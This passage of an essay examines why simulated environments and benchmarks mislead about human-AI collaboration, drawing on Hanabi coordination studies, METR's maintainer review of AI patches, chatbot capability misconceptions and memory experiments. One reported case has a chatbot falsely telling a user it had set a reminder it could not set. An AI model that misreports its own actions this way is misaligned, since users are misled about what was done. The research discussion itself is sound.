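People can form a convention quickly. In a user study from *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021), pairs of people repeatedly chose actions in a simple joint task. In one version, the partners in three pairs chose different actions on the first try, but by the fifth try all three pairs were matching. A real crew has far more than five tries, and the names it settles on may depend on years of shared experience.

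In the invented storeroom, Assistant B's clarifying question can settle which of several known objects the person means, but not what a word means. If a real worker asks for "the coffin", no object on the list has that name, and B's rule covers only instructions that fit several objects. The experiment contains no requests that use unlisted names, so overlap fails for them and the measured gain of 20 points does not apply.

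The experimenter still had a good reason to fix the vocabulary, which was to study the effect of asking questions separately from word learning. If people had been learning new words during the experiment, the gain from asking would have depended on how much they had learned.

Whether the result is useful elsewhere then depends on whether using a convention is a separate skill from making one. Schlangen (2019), in *Language Tasks and Language Games*, points out that research on language tasks often makes a similar unstated assumption, that the abilities a task requires can be modelled apart from the rest of a person's language ability. He calls this separability. A further assumption, exhaustivity, is that a task brings out every aspect of an ability. If it does not, success shows only that a system has the ability in the form the task requires. In the invented storeroom, for example, understanding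 "red box" requires little more than looking up two words in a list.

### Conventions that last for one round

Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, gives a reason to doubt that the two skills are separate. In his view, people constantly strike small bargains about what their signals mean, who does what and which actions are allowed. They have no time to negotiate these bargains aloud, and doing so would already require a shared language. Instead, each person imagines what the two of them would agree on if they could discuss it, and acts accordingly. Chater calls this virtual bargaining.

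His best evidence is a game by Misyak and colleagues. Three closed boxes each contain a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which costs both of them many points. The sender knows what is in each box and can put a single token on one of them. The receiver then decides which boxes to open. The players get a new anonymous partner in every round, so they cannot build up a code together. What they do depends on what they both know:

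| What both players know | Where the sender usually puts the token | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| One banana, two scorpions | on the banana | opens the marked box |
| Two bananas, one scorpion | on the scorpion | opens the two unmarked boxes |
| Two bananas, one scorpion, and the receiver may open only one box | on a banana | opens the marked box |

The token means "open this" in the first case and "don't open this" in the second, though nobody has announced a change. A program that had learned from the first case that a token means "open" would open the scorpion's box in the second. A sender who knows there are two bananas, but also knows that the receiver doesn't know this, is much less likely to mark the scorpion.

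These results do not prove that people imagine a negotiation. As Chater acknowledges, people might reason about each other's choices in some other way. But a fixed list of signals and meanings cannot explain how quickly a signal's meaning reverses.

The banana game is also a synthetic environment, with boxes on a screen and points for a score. The experimenters did not fix the code in advance, so players could make their own conventions. Researchers can therefore study in the laboratory how conventions form, although the signals people invent there may be simpler than those of a real crew.

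Chater also argues that large language models do not try to communicate at all, and he doubts that training on huge amounts of text will produce this kind of improvisation. Some of his evidence is dated, such as GPT-3's answer that the sun has one eye. GPT-3 is a language model from 2020, so its answer is weak evidence about current models. His claim about improvised signals is more interesting, and researchers could test it by having people play the banana game with a language model.

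### Agents with private codes

Programs can form conventions too, but other players may not understand them. Researchers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which a program practises with a copy of itself and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns points. Because the two copies practise only with each other, they can settle on any code that works between them.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed how badly such agents can do with other partners. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. A player can give a hint by naming a colour or a number and pointing out all the partner's cards that match. Together the players build a stack of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points, and the third wrong card ends the game.

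Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 points with their training partners. When Hu and colleagues paired them with agents from other runs of the same training method, they averaged 2.52. One agent hinted at a particular colour to make its partner discard its first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

Hu and colleagues also describe a simpler game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they earn points: 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play choose a lever that pays 1. Separately trained agents will usually choose different ones, because nothing distinguishes the nine better levers, so they average only 0.11 points. They would do much better if both chose the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that stands out.

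The method they propose, other-play, trains agents to prefer such choices. During training in Hanabi, each agent sees the colours relabelled at random, so a private code that depends on a particular colour stops working. This raised the average score with separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predict whether a card is playable raised it further, to 22.07.

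Other-play could not help the packer and the carrier if the two signals were completely interchangeable, since neither code would stand out. People often share some background that makes one option more obvious, such as an earlier job where one ring always meant "careful". Simulated worlds tend to leave out this sort of background.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with a self-play agent and one with an other-play agent. They averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games with the self-play agent, compared with 15.75 points and 45% of games with the other-play agent. Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary, which is fair for 20 people and two agents. The same self-play agent averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training.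 A reader who had seen only that score would have expected the agent to do far better with people.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll and colleagues found the same problem in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve soups in a cramped kitchen. Agents trained by self-play cooperated poorly with people. An agent trained with a model of human play did better.

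Later studies suggest that no single human convention would have been enough. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test of four agents with 25 people. In one kitchen, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and only the agent trained with a varied set of conventions did better. The people in the study also followed several conventions. But an agent can train with many partners and still miss what a particular person is doing. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a player fetches only tomatoes, but the agent adds onions anyway, and the resulting mixed soups are worth nothing.

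### Reading more than the hint contains

A low score with a new partner shows that something went wrong, but it does not show how much the players had relied on unspoken meaning. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, found a way to estimate this in Hanabi. Each time somebody plays a card, they calculate how likely it is to be wrong if the player uses only what the hints literally say and the cards in view. Suppose eight cards remain that the hidden card could be, and three of them would fit on the table. The predicted chance of failure is then five in eight, or 62.5%. The convention gap compares such predictions with what happened over many plays:

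`convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate`

If players regularly do better than the prediction, their partners' choices of hints must have conveyed more information than the literal words, assuming a fair shuffle and no secret signals. Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to public records of games between people and of games between people and three older AI agents. Outer gives informative hints. Intentional chooses hints according to what it wants the person to do next. Full does the same and also interprets the person's hints as signs of what the person wants it to do. The researchers ran their own simulations of games between AI agents.

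| Who played the cards | Predicted failure | Actual failure | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 points |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 points |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 points |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 points |
| AI agents with AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 points |

People took similar literal risks with all three agents but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The difference remained when Fukushima and colleagues compared each person's games with different agents, so it was not simply that better players had been paired with Full. People's ability to infer what is left unsaid evidently depends on their partner as well as on themselves.

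The results differed especially for cards that no hint had pointed to. In human pairs, the predicted failure rate for these cards was 68.5%, but the actual rate was only 22.3%. With AI partners, the predicted rate was 72.2% and the actual rate was 84.3%. Perhaps people read a meaning into the AI agents' hints that was not there, although the gap alone cannot prove this.

The gap has causes other than conventions. A partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap. The near-zero figure for pairs of AI agents mostly reflects caution, since about 82% of their plays carried no literal risk and so had a gap of zero. The human pairs came from an online platform whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so casual players may well have a smaller gap.

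Fukushima and Puphal compared the human pairs with a series of trained agents. The most advanced agent averaged 24.16 points a game, against 18.52 for the people, but its convention gap was smaller, at 21.7 points. People did best, relative to the agents, when a hint pointed to one card and the partner concluded that a different card was safe to play, and none of the agents had learned to use such hints nearly as well. A high score therefore does not show that an agent has learned the conventions people use.

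The researchers also prevented the agents from making certain kinds of plays. Blocking one kind lowered the score only slightly more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, partly because the agents conveyed the same things in other ways. Blocking several kinds together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the reductions from blocking each alone added up to only 0.77. If people adapt like this too, removing a single means of expression from an experiment may look harmless, but a fixed vocabulary removes many at once.

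None of these agents is a language model. A language model has learned from human writing, so it starts with the ordinary meanings of words and perhaps the published conventions for Hanabi. Self-play agents had to invent their codes from nothing, so their low scores with strangers are a poor guide to how a current language model would do. But a language model's training data can't include nicknames that a storeroom crew never wrote down. Researchers could measure the convention gap for people who play Hanabi with a language model, because it can be calculated from a record of the games alone.

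### When the meaning is clear and the behaviour is wrong

People can understand each other and still behave badly. In another of Chater's examples, a woman at a crowded conference sees a colleague arrive, points to her own name badge and gestures towards the registration desk. The colleague understands from convention and context that she can collect her badge there, but a norm also requires her to respond. If she stands still and gives no sign of having understood, she will seem rude or confused. If she has already registered, she can hold up her conference pack to explain why she isn't moving.

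When an assistant gets a convention wrong, it brings the wrong object and the success rate falls, but it can break a norm and still bring the right one. Suppose Assistant B works in a real storeroom and asks a worker over a loudspeaker whether he wants the large box or the small one while he is on the phone to a customer. He answers and gets the right box, so the round counts as a success. The success rate would not reflect that he switches the assistant off the next morning.

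A rule can have features of both a convention and a norm. For example, a software project may require programmers to indent their code with spaces instead of tabs. Programmers call this a coding convention, and the choice is arbitrary. But in most programming languages the code runs the same way with either, so the rule does not fix the meaning of anything. Within the project it works as a norm, and a programmer who ignores it can expect an objection.

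### Code that passes the tests

Software is a good place to measure the difference because the same work can be judged in two ways. Automated tests check whether a program does what it should, and maintainers, the people responsible for a project, decide whether to merge a proposed change, or patch, into the shared code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared these judgements twice.

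The first study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent based on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and passed all of a task's tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches and judged none ready to merge.

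That zero is less dramatic than it sounds, because only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. The reviewers also rejected the 11 that had failed. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other quality problems. One did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable, much less than it would take to write one from scratch.

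For the second study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems with an automated grader. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 by people, without being told which were which. For each patch, they said whether they would accept it or request changes, and why.

The human patches served as a check on the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of them even though the projects had previously accepted them all. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. Without it, the difference would have been about 35 points, and readers would have attributed to the models some disagreement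 that also affects human work. METR concludes that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged, even after this adjustment.

The 24-point gap measures everything the automated grader misses, and only part of it concerns norms. The maintainers rejected some patches because the code did not solve the problem or broke something else, ordinary mistakes that the tests had missed. They rejected others for their quality, for instance because the code was too long or ignored the project's standards. Only the rejections for quality resemble the case of the loudspeaker in the storeroom, where the assistant did what the worker asked and still behaved unacceptably.

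METR lists several other limits. The maintainers made hypothetical decisions about old problems, without the automatic checks they normally use. They ignored missing tests, which made it easier for the AI models to pass review. But each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer normally receives comments and improves the patch. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and thinks better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current systems.

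Some gap may remain, though, because developers train many models with automatic tests, which a computer can run cheaply millions of times. METR noted in 2025 that models may therefore improve faster on work that such tests can check than on work they can't. It left open whether other AI systems can judge the remaining qualities well enough to be used in training.

Unlike the invented storeroom, SWE-bench Verified uses real problems, projects and human solutions, which makes METR's result more worrying for simulations. Changing only who judged the answers lowered the scores by 24 points.

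### Writing the norms into the simulation

An experimenter might reply that this is no reason to distrust simulations, because they can include norms too. Tau-bench already gives the AI system a company's rules to follow. The designer of the invented storeroom could deduct a point whenever the assistant interrupts a phone call, so that the score reflects at least one norm.

Experimenters can easily build in norms that people have already written down. Software projects have style guides, and a linter can check formatting automatically. Three of the four patches that passed METR's tests in 2025 had formatting errors. An experimenter could have caught many of them without asking a maintainer by adding the linter to the grader. Experimenters can also easily require every patch to include documentation and tests.

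Checking whether the documentation is good enough is harder. METR's categories include code that is verbose, brittle or hard to maintain. People can agree that code should not have these faults but disagree about whether a particular patch has them. The maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted, which suggests how large such disagreements can be. Changed standards or the artificial review may explain some of these rejections. But anyone writing the maintainers' norms into a simulation would still have to choose between judgments made by different maintainers at different times.

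Exceptions cause a similar difficulty. "Don't interrupt a phone call" is a sensible rule, but it shouldn't apply when a shelf is about to fall on the caller. In the banana game, even the simple rule "mark the good box" stopped applying when there were two good boxes, and applied again when the receiver could open only one of them. People handled each case immediately, using what they both knew. A designer can add exceptions one by one, but covering every such case would require anticipating every combination of things two people may know about each other.

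Some norms are difficult to list because people do not think of them until somebody breaks them. Workers in a real storeroom, if asked for their rules, would probably mention forklifts and fire exits. They might not mention that workers don't correct an older colleague in front of the manager, since no colleague has ever done it. An assistant might break this norm by asking an older worker "Did you mean the small one?" in front of the manager.

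The experimenter can look for these norms as METR did. After each version of the simulation, people from the target setting read or watch a sample of the assistant's behaviour, including the rounds it passed, and say what they would object to. The experimenter adds their objections to the scoring and shows the next sample to different people. If the fifth group raises objections that none of the first four did, the scoring is still incomplete. If several groups in a row raise no new objections, it becomes much more plausible that the assistant respects the ordinary norms of that workplace, at least in the situations sampled.

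Judges who read a transcript may be more patient than workers who hear the same question for the twentieth time that day, so this method will miss some objections. Norms can also change once the assistant arrives. METR expects that maintainers may revise their standards as AI agents write and review more of the code. Workers might come to accept questions over the loudspeaker, or forbid them. An experimenter who asked about their norms before the assistant was installed could not have recorded either rule.

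## Finite objects and unrecorded histories

The invented storeroom contains 12 listed objects, and each round begins as if nothing had happened before it. A real storeroom may also contain goods that nobody has entered in the stock system, and its workers remember earlier mix-ups. An experimenter can easily lengthen the list, but giving a simulated user a realistic past is much harder.

### What a complete list is worth

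A blind guess at one of 12 equally likely objects is right 8.3% of the time. Identifying the object with certainty takes log2(12), or about 3.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. Four yes-or-no questions are always enough, because four answers can distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases. If "the red box" fits three of the objects, those words cut the possibilities to a quarter, which supplies 2 bits. The other 1.6 bits have to come from the answer to Assistant B's question.

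With 12,000 objects, the same task takes about 13.6 bits, and 14 questions are enough. Having a thousand times as many objects therefore adds only ten questions. Real questions rarely split the possibilities evenly, but the length of the list still seems a fairly minor simplification.

The completeness of the list matters more, because it lets the assistant work by elimination. If the person wants none of the other 11 objects, they must want the twelfth. In a real storeroom, they could also want something that arrived this morning, and an assistant that relies on elimination would still bring the twelfth object.

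Suppose 15% of real requests concern something that is not on the experimenter's list of objects. An assistant that always chooses from the list gets all of these wrong, so its accuracy on real requests cannot exceed 85%. It could still score 100% in the laboratory, because the experimenter drew every target from the list.

The list can also make a worse assistant look better. Imagine two more invented assistants. One always picks from the list and does so perfectly. The other can also reply that it does not have the object. It recognises 80% of the unlisted requests but wrongly turns down 5% of the listed ones. If a correct refusal counts as a success, they score as follows:

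| Assistant | Simulated storeroom | Real storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks from the list | 100% | 85% |
| Can say that it lacks the object | 95% | 0.85 × 95 + 0.15 × 80 = about 93% |

A developer who saw only the simulated scores would remove the ability to refuse, since refusing only causes mistakes in the simulation. The experimenter could prevent this by asking for absent objects in some rounds, but would need data from a real storeroom to set the right share of such rounds and to know what kinds of absent objects people ask for.

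Some real settings do have complete lists. Schlangen notes that a simulated game of chess or Go can fully model the real game, whereas a simulated house interior can only approximate a real one. A flight-booking system falls in between, because the company can sell only the seats in its records but a customer may ask for one that isn't listed.

### Objects, actions and things that do not exist

A list also determines what counts as one object. Suppose the invented storeroom stocks jars in shrink-wrapped trays of six. The buyer counts trays and the cook counts jars, so "bring me two" means 12 jars when the buyer says it and two when the cook does. If the software lists each tray as one object, it will treat two trays as the correct answer to the cook's request. Assistant B would not ask which unit the cook meant either, because only one kind of object on the list fits the request.

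Actions need similar decisions. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained a program to follow instructions in a simulated room. An object counted as "lifted" once the program had held it above half a metre for two seconds. A program needs some threshold like this, but a person who wants a parcel off a wet floor would be happy with ten centimetres.

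People also propose actions that the designer never thought of. The philosopher John Haugeland imagined such a case in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, which The Universe of Discourse's *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026) quotes at length. Somebody offers SHRDLU, the blocks-world program, a squirt gun in exchange for a big red block. The word "trade" isn't in its vocabulary. The person explains that a trade is a free exchange of property, but "free" isn't in its vocabulary either, and each further definition contains another unknown word. Haugeland would have preferred a counter-offer, but making one would require knowing, for example, that a second squirt gun is worth less than the first, and he saw no natural limit to what might become relevant.

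The blogger made the same offer to the language model Claude, after asking it to pretend that it had access to a blocks world. Claude replied that it had no way to accept a squirt gun, but offered to add a red block anyway. When the blogger proposed designating the gun as Claude's property, Claude agreed to the trade. This was one informal conversation, but it suggests that the unknown words are no longer the obstacle. The simulated world may still be closed. If the software for a storeroom has no field for who owns a box, a language model can negotiate a trade fluently without changing anything in the storeroom.

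Real users also request things that do not exist. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such requests in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, handled only text, and could not open web pages, run programs or remember earlier conversations. The researchers used a language model to screen 11,429 conversations about Python code, then checked the candidate requests by hand.

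They found 450 conversations, about 4%, in which a user's request required an ability the chatbot lacked. In 221 of them, the user expected it to read something on the internet. Another 84 asked it to run code, and 62 wanted a picture, a sound or other non-text output. The true share is probably higher, since the screening may have missed cases. But some users may have known that the request was impossible and wanted to see what would happen.

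The chatbot often did not tell users it lacked the ability. O'Brien and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and found an explicit correction in only 25.3% of conversations about internet access and 35.7% of conversations about running code. When one user asked for a reminder to call somebody in two days, the chatbot replied that it had set one for 2 p.m., although it had no reminder function.

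Some of these failures were easier to notice than others. The 62 requests for pictures and the like came from 62 different internet addresses, so apparently nobody tried again in a later conversation. Requests for internet access came up in more than one conversation from 18% of the addresses involved, perhaps because an invented summary of a web page looks like a real one. Another possible explanation is that people who saw an obvious failure stopped using the chatbot.

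Many current chatbots can browse the web and run code, so the capability gaps described in this study are partly out of date. But an experimenter who requests only what the assistant can deliver would not discover such gaps in any system.

### The paper plane and the duck

Critics of early AI thought that simple worlds left out the hard part of understanding, not just some objects. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus recall that early programs solved certain easy problems but gave no reason to think the same methods would work in the real world. In their view, everyday thinking presupposes a background of common-sense understanding that a program for a toy problem can do without.

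Minsky and Papert had themselves made a similar complaint in 1969 about perceptrons, the simple neural networks of a rival research programme. They wrote that perceptrons usually worked well on very simple problems but got much worse as the tasks became harder. Much larger and deeper neural networks now underlie every major language model. The critics were right that early success did not guarantee later success, but an approach that failed to scale up at first could still succeed later.

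Haugeland goes further and disputes the comparison with physics. In Minsky and Papert's story, an engineer ignores friction and still learns something about the real system. Haugeland replies that a frictionless wheel is a good approximation because real wheels deviate from it only slightly and in ways that a theory can locate. In the passage that Schlangen quotes, he says the blocks world approximates a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck", because common sense consists largely of dealing with the complications that the blocks world leaves out.

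The comparison is persuasive when the claim is about common sense in general. But we can still learn something about gliding from a paper plane, and we can use a blocks world to test whether a clarifying question picks out one of three pyramids. Haugeland did not mean to belittle SHRDLU's makers, whom he credited with an important discovery. Schlangen takes the passage as a warning to check that a simulation has not removed the difficulty it is supposed to test.

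Minsky and Papert hoped to build many small worlds and eventually "knit them together". Schlangen points out that this plan depends on a separability hypothesis, which he had also found behind language tasks. For worlds, the hypothesis is that the ability to handle the whole world divides into abilities to handle its parts, and that researchers can model these abilities one at a time and then combine them. Haugeland thought the micro-worlds had shown that the world does not divide up this way. His conclusion seems too strong, since the researchers may have had the wrong methods.

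Suppose an assistant in the invented storeroom finds the right box 90% of the time and the right invoice 90% of the time. The request "Bring the box that this customer's last invoice was for" requires it to do both. If the two abilities are separate and their errors are independent, about 81% of such requests should succeed. If only 50% do, combining the two tasks has created a difficulty that was absent when each was tested alone.

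Another reply to the critics is to build richer worlds. Hill and colleagues compared the same type of learning program in a flat grid seen from above and in a three-dimensional room seen from the program's own position. In both, the program learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed. They then tested whether it could put the other seven there without further training. The program succeeded 99% of the time in training in both worlds, but on the test it succeeded 40% of the time in the grid and 63% in the room.

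When Hill and colleagues gave the program in the grid a smaller view centred on itself, its test score rose to 60%, so the third dimension was not the main reason the richer world helped. The program apparently reused what it had learned more easily when it always appeared at the same place in the picture. A richer world may therefore help because of one specific feature, and adding a different one to the grid, such as realistic shadows, might not have helped at all.

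They also varied the number of words used in training. The program learned to obey instructions such as "find something that is not a box" when there were two objects in the room. After training with six words, it was right only 40% of the time with new words, which is worse than guessing. It was right 60% of the time after training with 40 words, and 78% after training with 100.

These 2019 results come from small networks trained from scratch, so they are weak evidence of how well current models generalise. They do show that a bare world can cause a failure that does not occur in a richer one. Hill and colleagues concede that they compared only synthetic environments, and that even the most realistic of these was much simpler than the real world. The experiment is therefore as much evidence for Haugeland's worry about bare worlds as against it.

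### A past that nobody logged

Even a simulator that contained every object would lack unrecorded history, meaning past events that shape an interaction but appear in no data available to the AI system or the experimenter. A simulator calculates its next state from its current state and the latest action, so it can include only the parts of the past that its designer chose to store. A real exchange also depends on promises, grievances and earlier failures that nobody logged.

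We can write the outcome as:

`Y = f(x, s, h)`

- `Y` is the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.
- `x` is what the assistant does.
- `s` is the recorded state, including the request and the log of earlier orders.
- `h` is the unrecorded history.
- `f` is the rule that turns the other three into an outcome.

Suppose the company installs the assistant from the invented storeroom, and two workers, Marta and Owen, each tell it to "do it like last time". The log has the same entry for each worker's last delivery, "six boxes delivered on Tuesday". The assistant had left both deliveries at the door. Marta wanted hers there, but Owen did not, and a colleague carried his to the workbench without telling the assistant.

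| Worker | Recorded state `s` | Unrecorded history `h` | Right action `x` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | six boxes delivered on Tuesday | the boxes stayed at the door | leave them at the door |
| Owen | six boxes delivered on Tuesday | a colleague moved them to the workbench | take them to the workbench |

An assistant that uses only `s` has no basis for treating Marta and Owen differently. If it chooses the door with probability `q`, it succeeds with Marta with probability `q` and with Owen with probability `1 − q`, so its average success rate is 50% whatever the value of `q`. If 70% of workers were like Marta, it could succeed with at most 70% of workers without asking, by always choosing the door. A better language model would not raise that limit.

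Asking would help, since the answer adds the missing part of `h` to the recorded state. But Assistant B asks only when an instruction fits several objects, and the doubt here is about a place. Other histories are harder to ask about. For example, if Owen has stopped giving the assistant fragile goods because it once broke something, he may see no reason to tell it why.

### Why more simulated runs do not help

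The designer of a simulation has to substitute something for `h`. Suppose she assumes that 90% of people who say "like last time" mean the door. An assistant that always chooses the door then succeeds in 90% of simulated rounds. The standard error of this estimate is 3 percentage points after 100 rounds and 0.3 points after 10,000. If only half of the real workers mean the door, the estimate is still 40 points too high.

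With more and more rounds, the simulated success rate approaches the first of these sums, but the company needs the second:

`simulated: sum over h of f(x, s, h) × Q(h)`

`real: sum over h of f(x, s, h) × P*(h | s)`

`Q` is the shares the designer assumed, and `P*` is the real shares among people with the same recorded state. Extra rounds only make the estimate of `Q` more precise, and the designer already knew `Q` because she chose it. The real sum has the same form as the transport formula, with `h` as the kind of case. An observer could count how many requests were answerable, but cannot count histories that nobody recorded.

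Real workers bring their histories with them, so if the company randomly assigned assistants to its own workers, both groups would probably contain similar shares of people like Marta and people like Owen. The company could then estimate the average effect without learning `h`, although it still would not know what each worker meant.

Unrecorded history doesn't make a simulated result less valid when it leaves the outcome unchanged. If the storeroom has only one red box, "the red box" refers to the same box for Marta and Owen. A simulated result about such requests may still be wrong for other reasons.

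### Failures that carry over

Logs of real conversations show how one failure affects what comes next. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied how people and assistants build common ground, which is what each takes the other to know and accept. They compared WildChat and logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat with MultiWOZ, a set of crowdsourced booking dialogues in which a person plays the assistant. A language model labelled each turn, for instance as a clarification or a correction, and three of the researchers checked a sample of the labels.

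AI assistants clarified something in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the human assistants in MultiWOZ, while users talking to AI did so in 6% of theirs. The assistants differed more in how often they were corrected. Users had to correct the assistant in 18% of their turns with AI and 3% with a person. The tasks also differed, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the assistants.

Problems tended to follow one another. In WildChat, users signalled a problem in their first turn 12% of the time, and when they did, they did so again in the next turn 30% of the time. About 3.6% of conversations therefore began with two such turns, whereas a simulator that drew each turn independently at 12% would start 1.4% of conversations that way. The first failure may have caused the second, or a difficult request may have caused both.

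Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user retrying an instruction from the previous half hour. The chatbot had no memory of the earlier attempt. Shaikh and colleagues could find these restarts only because the dataset links each user's sessions. If a user had complained to a colleague about the chatbot between attempts, the complaint would not be in the logs.

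O'Brien and colleagues found real users making requests like "do it like last time". One user began a new conversation by asking the chatbot to redo "the previous programming problem you solved" and round the answers to dollars and cents. The chatbot asked for details, and the user supplied them. Another user said that a laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics. The chatbot asked whether the user would like to continue that conversation, although it had no record of it.

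Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from users' first messages, such as a request for help removing a heart, with no further context. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 responded correctly in only 23% of cases on average. Their replies almost never included a question when one was needed, though they were nearly perfect on messages that needed none. Adding a prompt with instructions on when to ask raised one small model's score to 54%, so at least part of the problem was how developers had set up the models.

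### What memory adds

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations records some history that would otherwise go unrecorded, but the system itself mostly selects what to store. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 entries in the memory of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and found that only 4% came from an explicit request to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a rate of 4.64% in a sample of 7,051 updates. Such a system would have a record of Owen's workbench only if he mentioned it and the system stored it.

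A stored fact becomes common ground only if the user knows that the assistant has it. According to *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), a recent study by Chen and colleagues found that users thought ChatGPT's memory never forgot, and that most were surprised by what it had kept. If the system fails to retrieve a stored fact, the user may not notice, because they never saw the answer that the fact would have produced.

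Retrieval can also separate facts that belong together. In a test case from *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a memory system found the right procedure for writing a brief and several records about the revision, but missed that another email determined who should prepare the revision and when.

Studies that follow real users for months are still uncommon. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) describes one that collected voice commands from 15 older adults at home for 18 months, but to study changes in their thinking rather than the assistant's memory.

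In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) tested memory directly. From November 2025 to February 2026, 40 paid participants kept a diary by talking to "Luke", a companion built on the language model GPT-4.1-mini. They wrote about whatever they liked and rated each of the 1,872 sessions from 1 to 7. For each session, the software randomly chose one of seven memory settings. The smallest gave the model a summary of earlier conversations, and the largest added every earlier message.

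On existing memory tests, which ask direct questions about past conversations, accuracy rose from 19.7% with the smallest setting to 70.1% with the largest. Satisfaction hardly changed. Among the 29 participants with usable ratings, every setting differed from the summary alone by less than 0.06 standard deviations.

This may be partly because memory rarely came up. Sumida and colleagues found 147 moments when a user or Luke clearly referred to an earlier conversation, about one for every 73 messages from users. Existing tests that use whole conversations attach questions to 15% to 24% of users' messages, so they greatly exaggerate how often people openly rely on memory. The search missed moments when memory mattered but nobody mentioned the past.

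The model also often failed to use what it could retrieve. Sumida and colleagues selected 72 moments when a user referred to the past and gave the model every earlier message. It correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts but mentioned only 7.9% of those facts in its ordinary replies. For example, when one user planned to relax with music that someone had recommended, the model wished the user a peaceful moment without naming any of the music, although it could list the artists when asked.

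A good reply need not mention every fact, so the 7.9% figure understates the model's performance. Its replies showed at least some memory of the topic in 22.2% of cases, and those of the newer GPT-5.5 did so in 53.4% when it had only the summary. Sessions in which the reply showed such memory had ratings 0.56 standard deviations higher, but this result comes from only 48 sessions with 16 people, and the successful replies were not randomly assigned.

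The lack of an effect on satisfaction also supports only a narrow conclusion. Every setting included a summary, so the experiment tested only the value of additional memory. Of the 40 participants, 37 were women. All 40 were writing a diary, where a vague reply does little harm, whereas forgetting the workbench in a storeroom would send the boxes to the wrong place.

Simulated tests of memory omit much of this. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) presents Memora, a test that uses artificial conversations in which users state explicitly what has changed. The paper acknowledges that real users change facts implicitly and contradict themselves, and so infers that a system that fails in the simulation is unlikely to succeed in real use. But in 62 of the 72 moments in *MemUse*, the user restated the earlier information, with words such as "As I mentioned before". A forgetful system may therefore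 cope better with real people than its score suggests, although they have to repeat themselves.

A system can also bring up the past at the wrong time. In eight rated sessions, Luke raised an old topic when the user had just started another one or was about to leave. Ratings in those sessions were about half a standard deviation below the user's average. Eight sessions are few, but users of AI companions interviewed in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) also wanted memories to fit the situation. One of them would have found it more acceptable if the companion had asked before using a memory. In the invented storeroom, the assistant could ask, "At the workbench, like on Tuesday?", which would also let Owen correct it if he had changed his mind.

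## Simulated consequences

Participants in the invented storeroom know that they lose only a point for a wrong box. They may still play as well as they can, but they have less reason than a warehouse worker to check what the assistant is doing, and no reason to hide their own mistakes.

### What people believe about the consequences

People act on the consequences they expect, which may not be the ones that follow. That makes four combinations possible:

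| The person believes the consequences are | They are in fact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| real | real | a warehouse worker sends out an order |
| real | simulated | a student thinks a button will give a mouse an electric shock, but no shock follows |
| simulated | simulated | a participant plays the invented storeroom for points |
| simulated | real | a trainee thinks an order is for practice, but the boxes go to a customer |

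In most laboratory studies the consequences are simulated and the participants know it. Experimenters usually have to deceive participants to make them believe the consequences are real. The opposite mistake, taking real consequences for simulated ones, is more likely to happen by accident. For example, an AI agent could mistake a live computer system for a test.

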